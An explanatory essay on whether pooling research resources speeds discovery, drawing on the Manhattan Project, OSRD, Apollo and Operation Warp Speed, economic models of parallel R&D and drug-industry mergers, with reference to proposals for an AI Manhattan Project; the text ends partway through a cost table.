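# Wartime and crash research programs as evidence on whether pooling resources speeds discovery

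## What does pooling research mean, and what would show that it saved time?

A crash program is a research and development effort that puts speed before cost, usually with government money and a fixed goal. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the most famous example. Crash programs usually involve some pooling, which means bringing money, people, equipment or information from separate efforts under one direction. The alternative is a dispersed effort, in which several groups work on the same problem with separate budgets and decisions. It is hard to tell whether pooling itself speeds discovery, because a crash program changes several other things at once.

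The question matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because of official calls for a national project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to Congress in 2024, and that the US Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. The question also matters for forecasting, since some models of AI progress treat all developers as one. In *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, a single planner makes every investment decision, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) follows one research frontier and adds rivals only later.

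### The programs

Most of the precedents come from four American programs. The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 under the Army Corps of Engineers, which built factories for bomb material in Tennessee and Washington State and a design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in November 1940 to develop microwave radar, which detects aircraft and ships by the radio waves they reflect. Congress decided in 1961 to fund Apollo, NASA's program to land astronauts on the Moon, and the first landing came in July 1969. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced on May 15, 2020, backed several Covid-19 vaccines at once and paid for manufacturing capacity before anyone knew which would work.

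A fifth organization, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), directed civilian war research in the United States from 1941. It paid for the radar laboratory and ran the early work on atomic fission until the Army took over that work. The main source on OSRD here is *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), a study by two economists based partly on the agency's contract records.

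| Program | Dates | Cost in dollars of the time | Size at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion | About 130,000 people; 0.4% of US GDP |
| MIT Radiation Laboratory | 1940–1945 | $28 million for OSRD radar research up to April 1943 | Nearly 4,000 people |
| Apollo | Fiscal years 1960–1973 | $19.4 billion | $3.0 billion in 1966; 0.4% of US GDP (all of NASA: 0.8%) |
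| OSRD as a whole | 1940–1946 | $536 million | About 1,500 staff, besides the scientists its contractors employed |

The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion and Apollo $98 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), which also gives their shares of gross domestic product (GDP). The count of 130,000 people comes from Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the figures for radar and OSRD come from Gross and Sampat. The rows overlap because OSRD's total includes its radar contracts and about $19 million of early fission research.

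The 0.8% of GDP often given for Apollo is the figure that Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, use for NASA as a whole. Apollo took $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in 1966, which explains only part of the gap between 0.8% and 0.4%.

### Four changes that arrive together

The most visible thing a crash program brings is more money. OSRD spent $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41 and $142.5 million two years later, 23 times as much. Money pays for staff and equipment whether they are in one organization or ten, and it lets a program pursue several solutions at once and use whichever works first.

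In wartime, however, skilled physicists, steel and machine tools were scarce, so a program needed priority over other claimants as well as money. The Manhattan Project held a government rating, AAA, that forced suppliers to put its orders first. OSRD ranked its own projects for the same purpose and placed radar, fission and penicillin near the top. Unlike money, priority moves goods from one user to another, so a gain for the favored program may delay someone else's work, which matters for any estimate of time saved. Bush, the engineer who headed OSRD, put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready during the war.

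Central direction means one body decides which problems to work on, who works on each, which lines of research to stop and who receives the results. The researchers can stay with their own employers and in their own laboratories. Merging teams goes further, because people and equipment leave their old organizations for a common one. The Radiation Laboratory did this on a large scale. It began with about 20 scientists and drew in physicists and engineers from universities and companies across the country, most of whom worked in a single building.

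Strictly speaking, only central direction and the merging of teams count as pooling. A government could double the budget of every group in a field and give them all priority for scarce materials without pooling anything. American penicillin production came fairly close to this. OSRD's medical committee helped drug companies get equipment, passed technical information among them and negotiated relief from antitrust rules, but the companies remained separate and at first paid for the work themselves. The two kinds of help overlap slightly, since deciding who gets priority is itself a form of central direction.

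Proposals for AI also combine pooling with funding. Berg and Ho define an "AI Manhattan Project" by three features: the US government starts it, it consolidates private companies' computing resources, and total spending on computing reaches a share of GDP like that of the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They also estimate the effect of consolidation separately, which is the relevant comparison for whether pooling saves time.

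Pooling does not necessarily help. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging all Western projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. In its analysis, the combined computing power would probably speed development, while bureaucracy and a smaller number of independent innovators would probably slow it, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

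### Pooling by degrees

OSRD was one of many possible arrangements between a single laboratory and a dispersed effort. It grew out of the National Defense Research Committee, which President Roosevelt approved in June 1940 at the urging of Vannevar Bush and a few other senior scientists. The committee had eight members and no staff. At its first meetings it decided to hire universities and companies to do the research, a radical step when the federal government paid for very little outside research. A year later OSRD absorbed the committee, added medical research and gained the power to develop devices as well as study them.

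Projects on weapons and instruments usually began in small specialist sections, where civilian scientists met military officers. The section drew up a plan with a likely contractor, a cost and a duration. The committee voted on these plans each week, and Bush made the final decision. A typical contract stated the problem and the due date for the final report but left the method to the contractor. Gross and Sampat describe this arrangement as "centralized in direction but decentralized in performance". OSRD signed more than 2,500 contracts.

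Within that arrangement, research on some problems was pooled more than research on others. Most radar research took place in one laboratory. Fission research in early 1942 had three main sites. Columbia and Berkeley worked on different ways of separating the useful form of uranium, and Chicago worked on chain reactions. Malaria research was the most dispersed. Companies and universities around the country made and tested possible drugs, and many of the companies never signed a formal contract. The main central contribution was a shared catalog of compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions. Gross and Sampat attribute these differences to the nature of the problems. The parts of a radar set depend on one another, so the people designing them need to be close together, whereas a search through thousands of chemicals is easy to divide.

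Information did not flow freely under OSRD's central direction, either. For security reasons, its weapons divisions told one another only what the work required, and they sometimes fought over projects that crossed their boundaries. A program can therefore pool its decision-making heavily while sharing much less of its knowledge.

Recent papers on AI consider different degrees of pooling. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies pool funds to build the very expensive computing clusters used to train advanced AI models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. A precedent for sharing equipment is weak evidence about merging research teams.

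### What counts as time saved

The time a program saved is a comparison with a counterfactual: what would have happened, and when, without the program. To isolate pooling, one needs a further comparison. Let *A* be the date on which the program reached its goal, *C* the date on which others would have reached it without the program, and *D* the date on which a dispersed effort with the same money and the same priority would have reached it. Then

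total saving = *C* − *A* = (*C* − *D*) + (*D* − *A*).

*C* − *D* is the time saved by money and priority, and *D* − *A* is the time saved by pooling. Suppose a program finishes in year 5 (*A*), a dispersed effort with equal resources would have finished in year 7 (*D*), and the result would have come in year 10 without any program (*C*). The program saved five years, three through money and priority and two through pooling. If the dispersed effort would instead have finished in year 4, pooling delayed the result by a year, even though the program as a whole still saved five.

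The effects of money and pooling are harder to separate in practice, because they can depend on each other. Some equipment costs more than any single group could afford, even with a generous share of the funds. In that case, the money speeds up research only if it is spent in one place.

We know *A* from the historical record, but nobody can observe *C* or *D*, so both have to be estimated from indirect evidence. Four kinds of indirect evidence are available for the programs in the table and for Operation Warp Speed, and each has its own weakness.

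Rival programs with the same goal are the closest evidence of what would have happened without pooling, since they actually took place and their dates are known. But they rarely differ only in organization. Germany investigated an atomic bomb and did not build one, but Wellerstein, in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, points out that the Germans never committed the resources or manpower for a production program. Comparing the German program with the Manhattan Project therefore compares a small effort with a very large one, and doesn't show what a large but divided effort would have done. Rivals and allies also learn from each other. British calculations prompted the United States to expand its bomb work, a British device for generating microwaves gave American radar its start, and Soviet intelligence penetrated the Manhattan Project. The first country's work may therefore help a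 second succeed sooner, so the second country's date can understate how long an independent effort would have taken.

Comparing one program before and after pooling removes the differences between countries and keeps the goal and many of the scientists the same. The weakness is that other conditions may change at the same time. American fission research began in 1939 with a small committee and was still spending only a few hundred thousand dollars in 1941. It accelerated sharply after the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, and passed fully from OSRD to the Army in May 1943. The later period was far more productive, but Gross and Sampat note that OSRD handed the work over once scientists understood the basic physics and pilot plants were running. Pooling, money and scientific readiness all increased within about eighteen months, so a before-and-after comparison alone cannot separate their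 effects.

One can also compare different problems under one management, which holds the agency, the war and the leadership fixed. OSRD's medical committee supported both growing penicillin from mold and making it chemically. Monthly American output of the natural drug rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. The chemical route made little progress, although some scientists had promised results within months, and the program closed once natural production had succeeded. The natural drug was a known substance that companies had to learn to make in quantity, while the chemists did not yet know the structure of the molecule they were trying to build. Comparisons like this are good evidence that the kind of problem matters, but they provide little evidence about the effect of pooling because managers choose a form of organization to suit each problem. If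 radar research went faster than malaria research, the reason could be radar's single laboratory or the more advanced state of radar science in 1940.

Forecasts made at the time are useful because the forecasters did not know the outcome. An informed estimate of how long a smaller effort would take is the closest thing to a direct measurement of *C*. But forecasters were often the people asking for the money, and they were often wrong. Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, about a fifth of what the government eventually spent. The Congressional Research Service cites an even lower original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, against the final $2.2 billion. Cost errors that large are a reason to distrust dates forecast in the same period. An overoptimistic date for the smaller effort would understate the time the crash program saved, and an overcautious one would overstate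 it. Recollections written after the war are even less useful because, as Gross and Sampat warn, the leaders of OSRD had policy aims of their own when they described what it had achieved.

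## How can more resources shorten a research project, and when can they not?

Much of the theory of how spending more can shorten research comes from economists who studied American weapons programs in the 1950s and early 1960s. Its central idea is the time-cost trade-off, in which a project can finish sooner only at a higher cost. Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer set it out in *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), expanding on a suggestion they had heard at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

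Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, lists the three ways to shorten a project that the book described. A program can assign more staff, although each extra person speeds the work up by less than the one before. It can overlap stages, starting a later step before an earlier one has yielded all the information that would help, but people may then have to redo work. Or it can use parallel approaches, pursuing several solutions to one problem at once, some of which fail.

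Slowing a project down saves money only up to a point. Salaries and buildings cost money every month, so a project that drags on can cost more than a faster one. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted to the economists that there was no trade-off between speed and cost, because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer attributes this view to these overhead costs.

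There is little evidence from real projects because nobody runs the same research project twice at different speeds. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, analyzed 29 product innovations, relying partly on managers' own estimates. The much larger *Time Compression (Dis)economies* (2019) covers 459 oil and gas investment projects from 1997 to 2010 and supports Schriever. About 88 percent would have cost less if the company had moved faster, saving an average of $6.3 million for each month gained. But these projects were not searches for an unknown solution. They also ran at a commercial pace, and a wartime program that has already cut out idle time is more likely to have reached the point where going faster costs more.

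Overlapping stages is especially risky when the design is still changing. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty case studies of military projects conducted by the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force. In ten of the twelve airborne radar programs, developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it, although the underlying science was well known. A factory built at the time of that test might therefore have been built for the wrong device. Klein also compared six fighter planes and found that the one the military pressed hardest, with the largest initial funding, needed the most extensive changes before it entered service. He concluded that there was much to gain from rushing aircraft and missiles into testing, but that the same was not true of rushing them into production.

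### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Parallel approaches are the easiest of the three methods to analyze, and the standard example is a fighter aircraft that the economist Richard Nelson used in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter but does not know which design will turn out well. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 0.4 probability of showing that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes another 50 months and $100 million.

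With a single prototype, the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months, and the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. Building a second prototype at the same time adds $10 million but raises the chance of at least one good design from 0.40 to 0.64. The expected time falls to 20 + 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 50 = 50.8 months. The expected cost also falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million, because the program is less likely to have to complete a poor design.

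Two prototypes are both faster and cheaper than one here, which seems to refute the time-cost trade-off. Scherer replied that Nelson had left out a cheaper strategy, in which the Air Force builds one prototype, drops it if the test goes badly and then builds another. If it tries up to three this way, and completes the third whatever the test shows, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months.

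| Strategy | Expected time (months) | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 58.0 | 90.0 |
| Two at once | 50.8 | 88.0 |
| Three at once | 46.5 | 90.8 |
| Four at once | 43.9 | 96.5 |
| Up to two, in series | 62.8 | 84.0 |
| Up to three, in series | 65.7 | 80.4 |
| Up to four, in series | 67.4 | 78.2 |

All the entries follow from Nelson's assumptions. Moving from three prototypes in series to two at once saves 14.9 months for $7.6 million, or about half a million dollars a month. After that, each month saved costs more. A third simultaneous prototype saves 4.3 months and a fourth only 2.6. Nelson assumed that a month's delay cost the Air Force $1 million, so three at once is the best of the simultaneous strategies. No number of prototypes could bring the total below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing followed by 20 months of development.

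The result depends on prototypes being cheap. An earlier RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), found the case for parallel development clearest when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which alternative is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. Jet engines often met the last condition. Klein reported that a preliminary engine costing perhaps $5 million to $15 million could greatly improve predictions of how the finished engine would perform, whereas serious problems could still appear after a developer had spent more than $150 million. A program can therefore develop several designs early on and drop most of them before the expensive stages.

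### When the trade-off holds

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, analyzed problems with many possible solutions, each with only a modest chance of working. If each approach fails with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *N* approaches succeeds is 1 − *q*^*N*. With ten approaches that each have a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one success is 89 percent, regardless of the order in which researchers try them. The order affects time and cost, because researchers can stop once one approach succeeds.

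The next table applies Scherer's formulas to those ten approaches, assuming for illustration that each takes one period and costs one unit.

| Schedule | Expected time (periods) | Expected cost (units) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Two batches of five | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Five batches of two | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| One at a time | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Trying the ten approaches in pairs instead of one at a time saves two periods and costs half a unit more. Going from two batches to all ten at once saves only a third of a period and costs 3.4 units more. Scherer proved that cost always rises at an increasing rate as the project gets shorter if researchers divide the approaches evenly among the periods. Uneven schedules can be a little cheaper. With 60 approaches that each have a 5 percent chance of success, the cheapest plan over six periods tries 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17, which costs only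 3.3 percent less than trying ten each period.

In Scherer's model, the greater the benefit from each year of using a result, the more approaches a program should run at once to get it sooner. This is the economic defense of wartime programs that seem wasteful, because paying for several failures can be reasonable if a weapon might shorten a war.

Scherer then relaxed the assumptions one by one. The trade-off remains if some approaches look better than others, though researchers should then try the most promising first. It also remains if each failure teaches them something, but this favors trying approaches one at a time, because researchers who start them all at once cannot use the results of one to guide the others. The case for parallel work is stronger if extra successes are useful, for example because they differ in quality.

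Adding parallel approaches could reduce cost as well as time, at least for a project that would otherwise proceed very slowly, and this exception to the usual trade-off matters most for pooling. Teams working at the same time may give each other ideas, share equipment that is affordable only above a certain scale, or work harder because they are competing. Scherer doubted that these effects were usually strong enough to reduce cost, because researchers probably learn more from finished work than from work in progress elsewhere, and a small team can hire specialists as consultants and use an outside organization's equipment. But he admitted that there was little evidence either way.

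Parallel approaches also have drawbacks besides expense. In a published comment on Klein's paper, Scherer pointed out that they spread a small number of first-rate scientists over many efforts, when concentrating them on one is sometimes better. They can also overload the managers who have to choose among the results. Scherer had seen projects break down because managers had too many technical alternatives to handle.

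*Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, a later simulation study, found that adjusting a single project as new information arrives can work better than running several independent attempts and keeping the best. This happens when a team does not know in advance which factors matter and cannot test its work under realistic conditions. The parallel attempts may all finish on time, but the team cannot reliably tell which is best.

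### Steps that have to wait

A serial step must wait for the result of another step, so adding parallel effort cannot shorten it. Drug testing has several such steps. Researchers test a drug for safety in animals, then for safety in people, then for early signs that it works, and finally in hundreds or thousands of patients. A company can test many drugs at once, but each drug must still go through the stages in order.

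Serial steps put a floor under the length of a project. Suppose, as an illustration, that a project would take ten years, of which four are serial steps. If extra resources make the other six years' work go ten times faster, the project takes

4 + 6/10 = 4.6 years.

If four years of a ten-year project consist of steps that must be done in sequence, doing the rest ten times faster makes the whole project only about 2.2 times faster, and unlimited resources could not bring it below four years. If only one year were sequential, the same tenfold gain would cut the project to 1.9 years. The time a crash program could save therefore depends heavily on how much of the remaining work is sequential, which is hard to know in advance when nobody has solved the problem before.

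Resources can still help if they make a serial step faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-assisted work, treats new insight as serial. In its model, more copies of an AI system do not produce the insight sooner, but a system that thinks 100 times faster than a person could compress a year of such work into a few days. Faster thinking would not speed up a month-long experiment in the same way. Jones (2025) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that how much AI accelerates a whole field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

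### Duplicated work

Even where work can run in parallel, twice as many researchers may not produce twice as much, because some of them will make the same discovery or repeat the same failure. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and a model by Charles Jones allows for it with an exponent, λ (lambda). Research output grows in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. If λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles output. If λ = 0.5, doubling the staff multiplies output by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and it takes four times the staff to double output.

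Published values of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the results of many earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling resources raises output by 15 percent, and doubling output takes 32 times the resources. Papers that model the effect of AI on research often use higher values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, at which doubling resources raises output by 68 percent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) requires only that λ be at most 1 and describes it as a possible penalty for working in parallel.

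The average of 0.2 should not be applied directly to a crash program. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that published results are not a fair sample of all results. Estimates also tend to be higher when studies measure research by labor. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, points out that researchers have measured inputs in dollars or full-time staff, and have often measured output in patents. A country's patents per research dollar may be a poor guide to a single project with a fixed goal.

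Staff also need equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a version of its model in which thinking accounts for 70 percent of research effort, and physical work and equipment account for the other 30 percent. In that version, doubling the thinking alone raises output by a factor of 2^(0.7 × 0.75), or about 1.44, instead of 1.68.

These estimates describe what happens as research grows, whether in one organization or many, so they don't isolate the effect of pooling. Pooling could raise λ if a central director stopped teams from unknowingly repeating one another's experiments. But some work that looks like duplication takes a different approach to the same problem, and Nelson's and Scherer's models treat trying different approaches as the way to save time. A director who cuts these approaches along with the repeated experiments may lower the cost but delay the result.

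### What a merger can lose

Comanor and Scherer (2012), in *Mergers and Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, argue that mergers between large drug companies have reduced the number of independent attempts to develop new drugs. After a merger, managers often close projects they see as duplicates. Small biotechnology companies also have fewer places to seek money for clinical trials, so a promising drug has fewer chances of getting funding.

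One study used a model like Scherer's to estimate how many drugs a company should test at once for the same disease. For Phase II trials, which are early tests of effectiveness, it assumed that each test cost $50 million and each drug had a 30 percent chance of success. The most profitable number of drugs ranged from 2 to 14, depending on how much a successful drug would earn.

They then examined the trials that five leading American companies were running in 2009 and 2010. Only 12 of 83 Phase II trials, and 15 of 79 of the larger Phase III trials, were for a disease on which the same company was testing another drug. The companies rarely overlapped with one another either, since more than one of them was working on only 12 of the 55 diseases in Phase II. Eli Lilly, which had made no significant merger since 1989, did by far the most parallel testing, at 43 percent of its Phase II trials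 and 54 percent of its Phase III trials.

The outcomes of mergers provide more direct evidence, but they are mixed. After Pfizer bought Wyeth in 2009, it closed a laboratory, and by 2011 its research spending was nearly 20 percent below what the two companies had spent in 2008. Merck bought Schering-Plough in the same year and kept its research spending roughly constant. Comanor and Scherer also cite a statistical study by Bernard Munos, an Eli Lilly employee, which found that new drug approvals at large companies did not rise after substantial mergers and may have fallen slightly, while approvals at smaller companies rose modestly.

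This does not prove that mergers slow discovery, and Comanor and Scherer call their conclusions "suggestive rather than definitive". Companies with few promising drugs may be more likely to merge, so poor results could be partly a cause of the mergers. Eli Lilly is also only one company. Drug mergers differ from crash programs because they often aim to save money, whereas a crash program usually has a growing budget and less reason to close projects.

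The main reply is that one director can fund several approaches. Scherer's 2011 paper points out that a single company or government agency can run parallel approaches, as can a market in which many companies try their own ideas. The Manhattan Project, for example, began with five ways of producing bomb material. A central program may have an advantage, because it can make sure that its teams try different things. Denicolò and Polo, in *Duplicative Research, Mergers and Innovation*, show in a theoretical model that a merger can increase innovation by preventing duplicated effort. This is more likely when the innovation is valuable, when returns to research spending diminish slowly, and when the companies' projects would tend to succeed or fail together. An earlier model had found only harm from mergers because it assumed that the merged company would divide its budget evenly among its research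 units.

The reply works only if the director's approaches are as varied as those of separate groups would have been. If five approaches each have a 30 percent chance of success and succeed or fail independently, for example, the chance that at least one works is 83 percent. If all five depend on whether the same idea is correct, the chance is still 30 percent. Scherer warned in 1966 that teams inside one organization tend to follow a narrow line favored by its leaders, citing the Air Force's early preference for one method of protecting missile warheads from the heat of reentry.

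A sponsor can fund many approaches and still miss the right one, as happened with the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. The US military services awarded a dozen parallel research contracts to pack more transistors into a given space, but none succeeded. Fairchild and Texas Instruments saw the demand and developed complementary solutions. According to Comanor and Scherer, Fairchild's predecessor had repeatedly failed to win one of the contracts, so its staff had to continue with Fairchild's own money.

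## How did the Manhattan Project turn money into speed?

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of one director paying for several approaches at once. It also allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because American scientists studied atomic bombs for about three years on a small budget before the government began to spend heavily. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts spending at $15 million from October 1939 to September 1942, and at about $1.8 billion from then until August 1945. The more commonly cited total of $2.2 billion covers spending up to 1946.

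An atomic bomb works by fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of certain heavy atoms. This releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Natural uranium will not explode, because only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only about 1 percent heavier, so separating the two is extremely laborious. The alternative is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it from the used uranium.

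### The cheap years

German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, and its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. Private foundations paid for most of the early work in university laboratories. In July 1941 a British committee estimated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. In Ord's account, the head of the American committee filed the British report away without showing it to the scientists, and a physicist had to visit to ask why nobody had replied.

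The Army joined the program after Pearl Harbor, and in September 1942 it put General Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge. Within two days he had obtained a higher priority for materials and moved to buy the Tennessee site, a purchase his predecessor had put off.

Spending in the second period was about 120 times that in the first, but the first period was scientifically productive. The physicist Leo Szilard worked out an efficient reactor layout in July 1939, before the government had provided any money. By May 1941, chemists at Berkeley had isolated plutonium and found it 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to undergo fission. Most of the basic ideas therefore existed before Groves began spending his budget.

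### Five routes to bomb material

In May 1942 scientists were developing three ways to separate uranium-235 and two kinds of reactor to make plutonium. Gross and Sampat list them:

| Route | How it works | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Spinning uranium gas pushes the heavier form outward | Project leaders cancelled it in November 1942, after test machines kept failing |
| Electromagnetic separation | A magnetic field bends a beam of the lighter form more sharply | The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used it to make bomb-grade uranium |
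| Gaseous diffusion | The lighter form passes slightly more easily through a porous barrier | The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge used it for partial enrichment |
| Graphite reactor | Graphite slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going | Three reactors at Hanford, Washington, used it to make plutonium |
| Heavy-water reactor | Heavy water slows the neutrons instead | Project leaders dropped it in 1943 |

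That month James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior OSRD official, argued to Bush for keeping all five. He said they looked equally promising, but unforeseen delays might make one of them six months or a year slower than another, so discarding any at that point could mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). On May 23 the program's leaders recommended pushing every route to the pilot-plant stage and planning for full production.

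Accounts differ on the number of these routes. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a history published by the US Department of Energy, gives four for May 1942 because it treats the two reactors as one process. Gross and Sampat count three "viable paths" in 1943: electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and the graphite reactor. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) counts three uranium and two plutonium paths. Lenfle mistakenly describes Conant's five as methods of uranium separation, though two were reactors. None of these counts include smaller efforts, such as the isotron, another separation device, which Princeton worked on until February 1943 according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chapter XI. Electromagnetic Separation Of Uranium Isotopes*.

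Three enrichment plants were running at Oak Ridge by 1945, but the third used a method that was not among the five methods. In thermal diffusion, liquid uranium hexafluoride fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter form of uranium collects near the hot wall and rises. The Uranium Committee had considered and rejected the method in 1940. The physicist Philip Abelson kept developing it for the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb program.

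By the spring of 1944 both large Oak Ridge plants were in trouble. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that Abelson's method could slightly enrich uranium for the other plants to enrich further. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to start up a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with about 100 in Abelson's own plant. The new plant, S-50, cost about $16 million, or 1 percent of the project's budget.

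Until then the project's leaders had treated the enrichment methods as rivals. They now realized that each worked best over a different range of enrichment, and by April 1945 they were passing uranium through S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. According to the Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb*, all three plants were needed to make enough enriched uranium for the only uranium bomb of the war. Lenfle argues that the plants were easy to link because they all produced the same substance at different concentrations. That probably understates the work, since Gosling reports that using K-25's product required an extensive redesign of Y-12's first-stage equipment.

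The late addition of thermal diffusion is mixed evidence about pooling. Groves could link the plants because he controlled them all, whereas separate owners might have resisted supplying a rival. But the method came from outside the project, and it was available in 1944 only because another organization had kept funding it after the central committee lost interest.

### Building before the processes worked

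In November 1942 the committee above Groves decided to take electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and the reactor straight to full scale. On December 1 Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. At that power, the reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Extracting the plutonium meant scaling up the laboratory experiment about a billion times.

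Nobody knew how large the factories had to be, either. In October 1942, Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for one bomb. He expected an error of perhaps 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was right to within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. In his memoir, Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten guests and a thousand.

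Building so early caused expensive problems. In January 1943, while the design of Y-12's separation tanks was still changing, Groves demanded that the first group be running by July. When that group started in the autumn, tanks leaked and magnet coils shorted out, and Groves shut it down in December. The first four groups did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Gosling attributes the breakdowns to the lack of a pilot plant. At K-25, construction went ahead although nobody could yet make an adequate barrier, the part the whole process depended on.

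The plutonium program skipped fewer steps. DuPont got the pilot reactor and extraction plant it wanted at Oak Ridge, although construction at Hanford began before the pilot reactor started up in November 1943. Tests at the pilot plant showed that the chemical process chosen for Hanford did not suit one of the later stages, so Hanford's engineers used a different process for that stage. The first large Hanford reactor shut down on its own within two days of starting in September 1944, because fission was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. DuPont had installed extra channels for uranium despite objections from scientists who thought the company too cautious, and the added fuel overcame the effect.

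These cases suggest that overlapping stages did less damage where the engineers had left room for mistakes. Nobody can say how many months the project saved by starting the factories early, because repairs and redesign took up some of the time gained.

### The switch to implosion

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 to design the bomb. The simplest design was a gun that fired one piece of bomb material into another to form a mass large enough to explode. The laboratory concentrated on a plutonium gun, because a gun that worked with plutonium would need only minor changes to work with uranium. A small group studied a backup design called implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it until it is dense enough for a chain reaction.

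In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from the Oak Ridge pilot reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. The cause was plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium stays in a reactor and absorbs another neutron. In the planned plutonium gun, the extra neutrons from this splitting would start the reaction while the two pieces of plutonium were still approaching each other, and the bomb would fizzle. The project stopped work on the plutonium gun on July 17, when the Hanford plutonium factories were already well advanced. Lenfle notes that the project still lacked a bomb design that could use plutonium, and that it had no workable supply of material for its other design.

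Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in two weeks and moved most of its resources to implosion. He told Groves that for a month the laboratory should be able to resume the gun work without losing more than a further month, in case the measurements turned out to be wrong.

The explosives had to compress the plutonium with almost perfect symmetry, which nobody had done before. Gillier and Lenfle (2019), in *Experimenting in the Unknown*, name the lack of theory as one of the main conditions the experimenters faced. According to Gillier's summary of the work, people ran the early tests simply to see what happened, not to compare hypotheses. The laboratory settled the design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on July 16, almost exactly a year after giving up the plutonium gun. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium implosion bomb on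 Nagasaki on August 9.

Keeping a small backup group clearly helped, because the laboratory did not have to start implosion research from nothing in July 1944. Having the bomb designers in one place probably helped too, since Oppenheimer could reassign people without negotiating with other employers. But Ord thinks implosion would probably not have been ready in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Some of the speed therefore depended on who was available, and a different organization might or might not have changed that.

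### What the money bought

Most of the money went to factories. The dollar figures below come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and cover spending through the end of 1945, and the shares come from Ord.

| Site or purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
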